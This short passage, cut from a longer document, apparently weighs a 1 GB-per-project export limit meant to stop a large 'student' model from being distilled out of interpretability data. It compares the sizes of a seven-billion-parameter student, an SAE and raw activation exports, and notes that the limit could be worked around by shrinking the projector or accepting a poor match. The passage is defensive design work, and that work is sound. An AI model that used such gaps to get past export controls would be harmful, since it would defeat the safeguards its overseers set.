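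Larger students are easier to block. One with seven billion parameters takes up 14 GB, about 40 times as much as the SAE, so a limit of 1 GB per project would block it while allowing most research results. The same limit on raw exports would allow only about 200,000 tokens from one layer. That is enough to check a finding by hand but far too little to fit even the projector for a large student without shrinking the projector or accepting a poor match.
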